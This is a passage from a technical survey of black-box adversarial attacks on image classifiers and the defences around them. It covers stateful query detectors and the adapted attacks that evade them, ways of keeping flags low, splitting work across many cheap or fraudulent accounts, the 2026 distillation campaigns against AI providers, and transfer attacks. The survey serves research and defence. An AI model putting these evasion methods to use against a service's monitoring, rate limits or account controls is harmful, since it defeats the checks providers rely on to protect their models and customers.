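The three years come from HopSkipJump's 1,125 queries at just over one query a day, so an attack that needs fewer queries would finish sooner. At one query a day, ADBA's 273 queries would take nine months, and Square Attack's ImageNet median of 11 would take eleven days. Those two attacks had an easier goal, since they accepted any wrong label, while Li and colleagues required a particular one.

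An attacker could also work on many pictures at once. Queries about a cat and queries about a ship don't resemble each other, so an attacker with 1,000 different pictures could send one query a day about each. After about three years, they would have roughly 1,000 adversarial examples.

Chen and colleagues made a similar estimate for an attacker who wants to keep a single account. If the service stores queries for 100 hours and the attacker waits that long after each of 97 detections, the waiting takes over a year.

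### The price of catching more queries

A defender can catch more disguised queries by flagging pictures that are less similar to earlier ones, but this also flags more honest queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) studies this trade-off in a simple model. The feature extractor rounds each of a picture's d values to the nearest whole number, so every value falls into a bin one unit wide. The defence flags a query only if all its rounded values match those of an earlier query. Each honest picture has its own set of bins and usually lies near their centres. The false-alarm rate α is the chance that it falls outside them.

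The attacker adds normal noise with standard deviation β to each value. A value at the centre of its bin is the hardest to dislodge, because the noise has to move it by more than 0.5. It stays in the bin with probability 2Φ(0.5/β) − 1, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. All d values stay in their bins with probability

(2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d.

The noisy query escapes detection if at least one value leaves. Since the original picture was in its own bins with probability 1 − α,

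detection rate ≤ 1 − [1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d] · (1 − α).

The bound printed in the paper has (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d in place of the square brackets. That is the probability that every value leaves its bin, but one is enough to avoid a match. For a CIFAR-10 picture at β = 0.2, this probability is about 10^−5,855, so the printed bound would allow practically perfect detection. The corrected bound is much stricter, as these values for d = 3,072 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% show:

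| Noise β, in bin widths | Chance that at least one value leaves its bin | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 0.125 | 18% | 82% |
| 0.15 | 93% | 7% |
| 0.2 | Almost 100% | 0.1% |

When the noise is a fifth of the bin width (β = 0.2), the defence is no more likely to flag an attacker's query than an honest one. Blacklight's bins are 50 colour levels wide, so this is noise of ten levels.

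Blacklight tolerates more noise than the model because it doesn't need every value to match. But real colour values can lie anywhere in a bin, and noise easily pushes those near an edge into the next one. If the values are spread evenly, noise of about 2.5 levels moves some 4% of them into another bin. On ImageNet, where Blacklight uses runs of 50 values, about 87% of the runs would then contain a changed value. This fits the experiments by Hooda and colleagues, in which the feature extractors of Blacklight and PIHA both did poorly on ImageNet once the noise exceeded about 2.5 levels.

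They also prove a bound for feature extractors in general, but it has little relevance to realistic attacks. The bound starts to limit detection only when the noise is about as large as the average difference between two benign pictures, which puts the altered picture as far from the original as an unrelated photograph.

Hooda and colleagues also confirmed that larger noise gives the attacker less useful gradients, so an attacker wants the smallest changes that avoid detection.

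### What a rejection gives away

An attacker can learn from the service's replies how small those changes can be, because the service rejects queries that are too similar to earlier ones and answers the rest. Feng and colleagues built attacks that use this information to adjust the size of the changes until most queries get through. If the service still rejects a query, the attacker replaces it with another. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the service uses.

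Making the attack's own test changes larger works better than query blinding, because blinding adds an unrelated change to each query, which makes it harder to tell what caused a different reply.

Chen and colleagues had considered a similar leak in their own defence but thought it too slow to be useful. They calculated that an attacker could learn about 5.6 bits of information on the detector from each banned account. Against Blacklight, an attacker loses only a query with each rejection, not an account.

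Feng and colleagues tried six attacks on 100 inputs from each dataset, with up to 100,000 queries per input. The table shows the highest success rate among the six, and the average number of queries in successful runs of the best adapted attack. CelebA-HQ is a collection of celebrity photographs.

| Defence | Dataset | Ordinary attack | With query blinding | Adapted attack | Queries, adapted attack |
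|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 33% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 0% | 25% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Blacklight | CelebA-HQ | 0% | 14% | 100% | 7,719 |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 29% | 35% | 99% | 191 |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 28% | 22% | 100% | 1,892 |
| PIHA | CelebA-HQ | 39% | 0% | 100% | 175 |
| IIoT-SDA | Malware | 91% | 14% | 100% | 615 |

Only Blacklight had stopped every ordinary attack, and IIoT-SDA had a serious weakness before anyone adapted to it. Not every adapted attack did well against Blacklight on ImageNet, where the adapted versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack succeeded on 50% and 38% of pictures.

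The ordinary attacks stopped at the first rejected query, so some of the improvement came from continuing after rejections. SurFree, a label-only attack that searches in random directions, succeeded against Blacklight on 71% of ImageNet images by replacing rejected queries, without adjusting the size of its changes.

Blacklight made attacks only slightly more expensive. NES needed about 900 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and 1,540 with Blacklight in place. At $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the extra queries cost less than a dollar. The largest increase was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet. Against the defence of Chen and colleagues, ordinary attacks were enough and used between 2 and 21 accounts on average.

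Stricter settings didn't stop the attacks. Feng and colleagues made Blacklight also reject queries that were less similar to one another, which raised its false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%. A service with a million honest queries a day would wrongly reject 9,000 of them instead of 2,000. Every adapted attack still succeeded on more than 63% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Combining Blacklight with PIHA didn't stop the attacks either, since the attacker can treat the pair as a single detector. The adapted Square Attack succeeded against the pair 95% of the time.

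If a service tried to hide its rejections by returning a random label, anyone who sent the same picture twice might get a wrong label for an unaltered picture, which is even better for the attacker than an adversarial example.

### Judging a whole sequence

Attacks adapted to evade detection keep each query just far enough from the earlier ones, but their queries still form a large group of related pictures. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that looks for such groups. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. Attack queries come to form a large, tightly connected graph, while most queries from honest users stay isolated or form small clusters. The defence adds up the similarities within each graph, picks out graphs with unusually high totals, and uses a neural network to decide which of them look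 like attacks.

In tests on four image datasets, this reduced the average success rate of Feng and colleagues' adapted attacks to 4.08%, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. The adapted Square Attack did best, with a 20% success rate on CIFAR-10. It can finish within ten queries on some images, and the defence doesn't judge a graph until the graph has about 15 queries.

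These results are encouraging, but the attackers had adapted to a different kind of defence. Their method assumes that a query gets through if it is far enough from each earlier one, which is no longer true. An attacker who knew about the graph could try to keep each connected group small, or make queries just different enough that the defence doesn't link them. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that larger steps would make attacks fail more often, but they didn't test an attack designed against the graph. They also trained the neural network on examples of the same six attacks they used in the tests.

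This defence also clears its records every 24 hours. It detects an attack after about 20 queries, so an attacker who stops before being detected can send about 20 a day. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attack would take 333 days on average, but their average of 6,721 queries includes some very slow attacks. SurFree needed only 167 queries on CIFAR-10, which would take just over eight days at that rate.

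### Honest near-duplicates

Some honest customers also send nearly identical pictures, for example from a security camera or a video. When Li, Zhang and colleagues submitted the frames of 100 face videos as separate queries, Blacklight wrongly flagged 31.68% of the frames, PIHA flagged 23.66%, and the researchers' own defence flagged 0.23%.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, use the classifier's confidence to tell attacks from harmless near-duplicates, such as images from a fixed camera. Their defence first collects groups of at least 15 similar queries. For each group, it tests whether the classifier's confidence in the label it gave the first query depends on earlier values of that confidence. An attacker chooses queries based on previous replies, so the confidence tends to drift as the attack progresses,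 whereas for a fixed camera it should vary more or less at random.

For each kind of 50-query sequence, the table shows how many out of 100 each defence flagged on ImageNet. The tuned version of Blacklight uses the settings that gave it the best overall accuracy.

| Sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 18 | 0 | 0 |
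| Noisy copies of one picture | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

In longer streams that mixed attacks with honest queries, the new defence averaged a 6% false-alarm rate on ImageNet, compared with 42% for Blacklight at its usual settings. Camera stills made up 2,000 of the 7,000 honest pictures in each stream, a far larger share than many services would receive. The stills were also in random order, which would hide any gradual change in the scene. The successive stills in the table are a better test, but a camera pointed at a sunset might still produce the kind of drift that the defence flags as an attack.

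Auditors need thousands of noisy copies of an input to certify a smoothed classifier, and Blacklight would mostly reject them. The new defence lets them through, but it may also let through NES, an attack that sends similar batches. The queries within a batch don't depend on each other's replies, so the confidence needn't drift until the attacker moves on to the next step. Lee and colleagues didn't include NES among the five attacks they tested.

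Requiring a second sign of attack can only reduce the number of queries a defence flags, because an attacker can escape either by making the queries less similar or by avoiding a drift in confidence. Lee and colleagues compensate by making the similarity test stricter and adding secret randomness to it. They also showed that Blacklight's test needed strengthening, because a version of the Boundary Attack evaded it by changing one value in each run of values, about one in 20 on CIFAR-10, by enough to alter most of the hashes.

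Lee and colleagues tried two of Feng and colleagues' adapted attacks against the similarity test alone, with 20 pictures per dataset and up to 50,000 queries. Neither attack succeeded on any picture. However, in the same experiment both attacks also had a 0% success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported 82% and 98%. Lee and colleagues probably ran weaker versions of the attacks, so the attacks' failure is only weak evidence for the new defence. The experiment also did not include an attacker who tried to hide the drift in confidence.

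### Storage and privacy

Summaries of past queries are cheap to store and quick to search. Chen and colleagues' method stores 512 bytes per query. They calculated that even if a customer sent 10.8 million queries in 100 hours, the most that Google's image API then allowed, the records would take up 5.5 GB and cost about 14 cents a month to store. A Blacklight fingerprint takes up to 1,600 bytes, or 1.6 GB for a million queries. Li, Shan and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture directly with a million others, while Blacklight searches its stored fingerprints in a few milliseconds.

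Chen and colleagues point out that a service puts its customers' privacy at risk if it keeps their pictures for longer than necessary. Storing only summaries reduces the risk, and nobody can easily reconstruct a picture from Blacklight's hashes. But the company can still check whether someone has sent a particular picture, because the defence makes the same check on each new query.

If the store covers all customers, an outsider could submit a photograph and learn from a rejection that another customer had recently sent it or something very similar. They could also send a well-known picture first, so that the service rejected everyone else's copy until the store was next reset. Separate stores for each account would prevent both problems, but an attacker could then spread similar queries over many accounts.

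## Rate limits and attackers with many accounts

A limit on queries per account doesn't stop an attacker who opens more accounts. How much it slows them depends on what an account costs and on whether the company can tell that several accounts belong to one person.

### What providers limit

Anthropic limits how many requests, input tokens and output tokens a customer of its Claude API can use per minute, according to its *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*. A customer who exceeds any of these limits gets an error message and a waiting time. The limits apply to a whole organisation and rise through three tiers (Start, Build and Scale). Anthropic assigns the tiers automatically, so customers can't buy a higher one, but they can request higher limits once they use half of their current ones. Each tier also caps spending, and Anthropic's *Rate limits* warns that a sharp rise in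 usage can trigger errors too.

These limits can be high. Anthropic's documentation gives an example of an organisation allowed 4,000 requests, 10 million input tokens and 800,000 output tokens a minute. At that rate, 50,000 queries take 12.5 minutes, provided the replies average no more than 200 tokens. A limit like this is better suited to keeping one customer from overloading the service than to stopping an attack.

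A limit per minute or per day controls how fast an attacker can send queries, but not how many they can eventually send. To stop a patient attacker, a company needs a spending cap, a limit on total queries, or a ban.

### Dividing an attack among accounts

Suppose a stricter service allows each account 1,000 queries a day. An attack that needs 50,000 queries takes 50 days with one account and half a day with 100. In general, Q queries take

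Q / (r · n) days

with n accounts and r queries per account per day. The attacker collects all the replies in one place, so dividing the work loses no information. There is a limit to the speed-up if each query depends on the reply to the one before. At one second per reply, 50,000 such queries take about 14 hours, however many accounts the attacker has. Attacks that estimate gradients avoid most of this delay, because they can send all the queries for one estimate at the same time.

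Bans make the attacker use up accounts rather than time. If the service closes an account after b flagged queries and the attack draws F flags, the attacker needs F/b accounts. With a ban after 20 flags, an attack that draws 20,000 flags needs 1,000 accounts. Working more slowly doesn't reduce this number unless old flags expire.

A thousand accounts may cost an attacker only about $1,860. In one quarter, Kasada, a security vendor, counted 13.2 million sales on criminal marketplaces of accounts described as verified, for $24.6 million in total, or an average of $1.86 each. That average covers accounts of all kinds, and those with paid access to a language model may well cost more.

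A company can make this much harder by linking accounts. Suppose the 1,000 accounts share ten payment cards, and the service closes every account on a card after 20 flags in total. The attacker then gets 200 flagged queries instead of 20,000. The limit depends on how many groups of accounts the company can't connect, and keeping accounts separate takes different cards, network addresses and habits for each.

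### Why some queries cost more

Many classifiers exist to block something, such as malware or pornography. A person who tries to get a prohibited picture past such a filter risks their account whenever the filter recognises it, but can upload harmless pictures freely. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore count flagged queries separately:

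cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of one that the filter flags.

Debenedetti and colleagues used rules that Facebook and Twitter published in 2023 to estimate how much flagged and harmless queries hinder an attacker. Facebook stopped users from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let them put 1,000 photos in one album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. The researchers concluded that one flagged query hinders an attacker as much as roughly 1,000 to 10,000 harmless ones.

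Existing label-only attacks get flagged on at least half of their queries. Two of the tested attacks, OPT and Sign-OPT, look for the direction with the nearest boundary, as RayS does. OPT measures the distance in many directions, while Sign-OPT mostly just checks whether a new direction is better. The table gives median query counts on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with the picture's original label as the one the filter flags. The last column assumes the attacker loses an account after seven flags.

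| Attack | Median distance reached | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2, 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 711 |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2, 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 | 549 |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2, 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 | 219 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2, 10 | 1,752 | 953 | 137 |
| Stealthy OPT | ℓ2, 10 | About 1.7 million | 686 | 98 |
| Stealthy HopSkipJump | ℓ2, 10 | About 1.1 million | About 610 | 88 |
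| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 | 256 |
| RayS | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 328 | 244 | 35 |
| Stealthy RayS | ℓ∞, 8/255 | About 390 | 103 | 15 |

The stealthy versions are Debenedetti and colleagues' own. The approximate figures follow from the ratios they report between each attack and its stealthy version.

The stealthy attacks draw fewer flags by replacing binary search. In a ten-query binary search between a harmless picture and a prohibited one, about half of the queries draw a flag. An attacker can get the same precision by moving from the harmless picture towards the prohibited one in 1,000 small steps and stopping at the first flag. This takes up to 1,000 queries but draws only one flag. An attacker who accepts a second flag needs about 63 queries at most. They take up to about 32 large steps until the first flag, then go back one step and cover the last gap in small steps.

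No such reduction is possible for attacks that only check which side of the boundary a point is on, because near a flat boundary half of these checks are flagged whatever the attacker does. HopSkipJump mostly makes such checks, so its stealthy version uses OPT's method of measuring distances.

Among the original attacks, those that need fewer queries also draw fewer flags. But counting flags does change which designs are worth developing. Of the ℓ2 attacks, OPT needs the most queries and draws the most flags, but its stealthy version draws fewer flags than ordinary HopSkipJump.

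Whether the stealthy version of an attack is cheaper depends on the service. Stealthy HopSkipJump saves about 340 flags but adds about 1.1 million harmless queries, so it is cheaper only if a flag costs more than about 3,300 times as much as a query. That ratio is within the range estimated for the social networks. But if a service charges $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the 2018 image-API price, and closes a $1.86 account after seven flags, a flag costs only about 110 times as much as a query, and ordinary HopSkipJump is far cheaper. Stealthy RayS saves about 140 flags and adds only about 60 queries, so it is cheaper wherever a flag costs at least half as much as a query.

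*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises this approach for neglecting the cost of harmless queries, and mentions stealthy attacks that send millions of them for every hundred flagged. The two ℓ2 attacks in the table still send about 200,000. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) notes that even a few hundred flags are enough to alert a defender. The small steps also produce long runs of nearly identical pictures, which Blacklight and similar defences are designed to detect. Debenedetti and colleagues left such defences out of their cost model.

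They also tried RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. To reach a median change of 32 colour levels, which is visible, the ordinary attack drew 172 flags per picture and the stealthy version drew 79. At seven flags per account, the attacks would need 25 and 12 accounts per picture, which would cost about $47 and $22 respectively at Kasada's average price. An attacker willing to wait would need fewer accounts, because seven violations on Facebook brought only a one-day restriction.

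### Accounts in the distillation cases

The largest known cases of coordinated accounts involve distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forbid customers to distil theirs without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In June, it made the same accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

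| Accused by Anthropic | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Alibaba | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | About 1,150 |

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic said it linked the accounts through network addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and other details of the requests. Some access came through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, replaced any that Anthropic banned, and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

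OpenAI and Google gave fewer figures. In a February memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, according to the Taipei Times (2026). *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google said it had recognised the campaign in real time. It attributed such attempts in general to companies and researchers around the world and didn't say how many accounts they used. A later report from the group describes attackers who register accounts automatically, pool them and exploit free trials.

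On 8 September 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies alleged that the companies spread millions of exchanges over different accounts, cloud platforms and resellers to avoid detection. The agencies also alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models.

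China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as common practice in both countries and accused the US of double standards, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the response didn't address the allegations against each company. The six companies didn't immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. DeepSeek had earlier said that the data for its V3 model came from web crawling and that it hadn't intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI, according to the news site The Slop. In July, the American companies Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, among others, had urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised extraction, as Caixin Global's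 *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports.

The counts come from a company with a commercial interest in the matter, and they cover only the campaigns it noticed. If they are roughly right, rate limits probably weren't the main reason for using so many accounts. The alleged Alibaba campaign ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June, so each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day. The organisation in Anthropic's documentation could send 28.8 million requests in five days, or in 50 days if replies averaged 2,000 tokens. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the alleged distillers needed accounts that hid who they were, and spares to replace any that Anthropic closed.

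### From copying a model to fooling it

These cases suggest that a well-funded attacker can obtain tens of thousands of accounts and tens of millions of replies. In Wang and colleagues' ImageNet test, their attack ADBA needed about 756 queries per adversarial example. At that rate, 28.8 million queries would produce about 38,000 examples. A limit per account therefore can't be relied on by itself to keep an attacker's total queries small. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) counts an attacker's ability to get round quotas and monitoring among the factors that set the query budget.

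An account is less useful for finding adversarial examples than for distilling a model. Distillers can ask ordinary questions, and may get hundreds of answers from an account before the company notices. Against a filter that closes accounts after seven flags, RayS gets about nine queries from each account. A query store shared by all accounts can also link RayS's near-identical queries. Distillers' prompts can be much more varied, though Anthropic noticed variations on the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times.

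The cases also don't show that a company would notice a small attack. The smallest campaign for which Anthropic or Google gave a figure involved over 100,000 prompts, while ADBA's median attack took 273 queries. An attacker targeting a single picture could finish long before their query volume looked unusual. This attacker may have little money, but needs only a handful of accounts if the service doesn't penalise flagged queries.

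### Identity checks, privacy and open access

A company can make accounts harder to get by asking customers to prove who they are. After the campaigns it reported in February, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often. Legitimate applicants may have little money or no established company, so stricter checks can exclude some of the people these programmes were meant to help.

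Identity checks also let some attackers through and burden honest customers. Kasada reports that organised groups sell ways around the checks on more than 50 platforms. Other attackers take over accounts whose owners have already passed. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for AI use he hadn't authorised, and an organisation whose bill came to nearly $1 million. Banning such an account punishes the victim. Honest customers have to hand over identity documents that could later be stolen, and those who need anonymity, such as a journalist working on a sensitive story, may have to stay away.

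Asking for documents only from heavy users would spare most people. It would work against an attacker who sends every query through one account, but the accounts in the alleged Alibaba campaign averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which many ordinary customers exceed.

Linking accounts by behaviour doesn't require documents, but the company has to compare its customers' payments, network addresses and prompts. The comparison will sometimes link people who only share an office or university network. If a service has a million honest customers and wrongly links 0.1% of them to an attack, it bans 1,000 innocent people. In the earlier example with 1,000 attacking accounts, half of all bans would be mistakes even if the service caught every attacker.

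Sharing information between companies makes such mistakes more serious, because an innocent customer could lose access to all of them at once. The US agencies recommended this sharing among model providers, cloud platforms and resellers because an attacker who spreads queries over several of them may look harmless to each. According to MeriTalk, the agencies also advised providers to alter replies subtly when they suspect distillation. An innocent customer may never find out that their answers got slightly worse, and so may not complain as they could about a ban.

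Researchers who test models for weaknesses are especially likely to draw suspicion because their queries look like an attack. A provider could give them verified accounts with higher limits and exempt them from automatic bans. It would also need a way to verify researchers who don't belong to a known institution.

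## Attacks that send few or no queries

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on a surrogate model and sends only the result to the target. The example often fools the target too, especially if the two models were trained on similar data. The attacker needs only one account to send a single image, and the company running the target can't limit or monitor the search because it happens on the attacker's own computer.

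### How a transfer attack works

The attacker usually starts by downloading several public models trained for the same task. They have white-box access to these surrogates, so they can compute exact gradients. To fool N surrogates f₁, …, f_N at once, they look for the picture x′ within the perturbation bound that minimises

Σ wᵢ · L(fᵢ(x′), y*),

where y* is the label the attacker wants, L is a loss that falls as a surrogate gets closer to giving that label, and wᵢ is the weight of each surrogate. The attacker then sends x′ to the target once.

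*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that an example that fools every surrogate is more likely to fool another model, and that the share of examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) notes that adding surrogates tends to raise this share but takes more computing power.

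The success of a transfer attack depends largely on whether it is targeted. An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if the target returns any of 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attack needs one in particular. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that untargeted examples transferred easily, but targeted ones almost never produced the attacker's chosen label on the target unless the attacker used several surrogates. Even several surrogates may not be enough. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019), targeted transfer on ImageNet succeeded 0.2% of the time with the best single surrogate and 3.4% with a group of surrogates.

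Published success rates can also overstate what a realistic attacker would achieve. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that in many tests, researchers assume without stating it that the attacker has the target model's training data or knows how many labels the model uses.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reviews an early explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues of why adversarial examples transfer between models. They argued that networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so a perturbation's effect depends mainly on its direction. Models trained for the same task learn similar functions, so a direction that works on one tends to work on another. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues found geometric evidence for this in *The Space of Transferable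 Adversarial Examples* (2017). For two networks that classify handwritten digits, the transferable examples spanned a space of 25 dimensions, and the two decision boundaries lay at similar distances from ordinary inputs.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces the similarity between models to the data. Pictures contain patterns that predict the label well, but people don't notice them and small changes can destroy them. Training for accuracy favors the use of these patterns in any model, so an attacker who alters them can fool many models at once. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), such patterns can account for much or even all of a network's high accuracy on CIFAR-10.

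A more recent explanation concerns how networks store information. ResNet-18 reads 1,000 ImageNet labels from only 512 internal numbers, so the directions that represent different labels have to overlap. This is called superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show that an attacker can exploit the overlaps. In their simplest network, the best ℓ2 attack from label j to label k changes input i in proportion to

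vᵢ · (w_k − w_j),

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that input, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which it reads the two labels. Rotating all the directions together doesn't change these products. Two networks with the same arrangement of features therefore have the same best attack, even if their internal numbers look completely different.

In one experiment, small networks were trained from different random starting points on artificial data. When the inputs varied independently, the networks arranged their features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised the transfer rate to 33%, and correlating all of them raised it to 98%. In a network with enough dimensions to keep every label separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

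These transfer rates come from toy networks, though vision transformers trained on real images also developed similar overlaps from different starting points. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but not that it is the only cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), which includes experiments on a ResNet-18, concludes that it is at least one cause. The superposition explanation is compatible with the others, since the data also determine how a network arranges its features.

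For a particular pair of models, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, identify three things that matter: the size of the target's gradient, how well the surrogate's gradient lines up with it, and how stable the surrogate's loss is. The first two follow from calculus. A small step of length s along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by about

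s · ‖g‖ · cos θ,

where g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients.

A surrogate's gradient can help an attacker search on the target even when it is nearly perpendicular to the target's gradient. Suya, Chi and colleagues found an angle close to 90 degrees between the two and concluded that the surrogate's gradient wouldn't help, but NES makes progress with estimates whose cosine with the true gradient is also close to zero. For a 224×224 color image, a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.05 would be as good as an NES estimate from about 376 random directions, which takes 752 queries.

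### Using queries to train a surrogate

An attacker without a suitable public model can train one on the target's outputs. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues (2016) have the target label a small set of inputs and train a surrogate on the labels. They then use the surrogate's gradients to create a new variant of each input, which doubles the set, and repeat the process. Starting from 100 inputs, three rounds take 800 queries. After that, their adversarial examples fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time.

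The attacker makes the 800 queries only once, so an attack on 1,000 pictures averages less than one training query per picture. Unlike in exact extraction, the surrogate doesn't need to match the target's weights, and it can even be a different type of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression both worked as surrogates for every type of target tested except decision trees.

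This method is harder to use on larger tasks. Suya, Chi and colleagues noted in 2019 that it had worked only on very small datasets. When Chen and colleagues tried a version of it against their stateful defence on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 14% of images, using 8,192 queries. It triggered a detection about once every 100 queries, half as often as the Boundary Attack.

### Short searches guided by surrogates

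If a transferred example fails, the attacker can use it as the starting point for a search on the target. Suya, Chi and colleagues recommend this hybrid attack. On ImageNet, it raised the targeted success rate from 3.4% to nearly 100%. On CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, it needed less than a quarter as many queries as an ordinary search.

In *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) instead use the surrogate at every step. The attacker moves the image along the surrogate's gradient and checks whether the target's scores improve. If they don't, the attacker tries the opposite direction, and then random mixtures of the surrogate's gradients for different labels. For Inception-v3, the search over mixtures covers 1,000 dimensions instead of 268,203.

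*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) searches over even fewer numbers. The attacker has about 20 surrogates and adjusts only the weights wᵢ. Each adjustment takes two queries, one with a weight raised and one with it lowered, and the attacker recomputes the adversarial example on their own machine before each query.

| Attack on an ImageNet classifier | Aim | Success | Queries per picture |
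|---|---|---|---|
| Suya, Chi and colleagues, transfer only | Chosen label | 3.4% | 1 |
| Lord and colleagues, VGG-16 | Any wrong label | 99.9% | 6 (median) |
| Lord and colleagues, Inception-v3 | Any wrong label | 98.6% | 18 (median) |
| Cai and colleagues | Chosen label | Over 90% | 3 (mean) |
| Cai and colleagues | Any wrong label | Over 99% | 1–2 (mean) |

Lord and colleagues used a single surrogate but a generous ℓ2 bound of about 12 on 224-pixel images, compared with 5 in the Square Attack tests. Surrogates reduce the number of queries most in targeted attacks. NES, which uses no surrogate, needed a median of 11,550 queries to produce a chosen label. The bounds and classifiers differ, but those differences can hardly explain most of the gap between thousands of queries and three.

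### What query defences miss

The defences in earlier sections try to deprive the attacker of useful replies, but a transfer attack doesn't use any. It needs only one query per picture. A stateful defence has nothing to match if the attacker has never sent a similar picture. Defences that distort scores but keep labels leave an adversarial example's wrong label unchanged. Input noise may correct some examples close to the decision boundary, but the attacker can push examples further past the surrogate's boundary before sending them.

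Tests against query-based attacks alone therefore don't measure robustness to transfer attacks. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tested an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier against 264 transfer attacks, one for each pairing of 24 public models with 11 algorithms. The classifier got 96.3% of unchanged images right, but 0.0% under the strongest attack. A strict query limit wouldn't have changed that result, though a real attacker would have to guess which pairing was strongest or use a few queries to find out.

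Transfer attacks also draw few flags from a filter. If three quarters of an attacker's examples get past the filter, the attacker draws one flag for every three successes, so about 21 pictures get through before the attacker loses an account at the seventh flag. In the tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, RayS drew a median of 244 flags per picture.

The attacker's main difficulty is not knowing which examples will work. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a study that found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given example would transfer. That uncertainty matters a lot to an attacker with one chance, but much less to one who can try many unrelated pictures.

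### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

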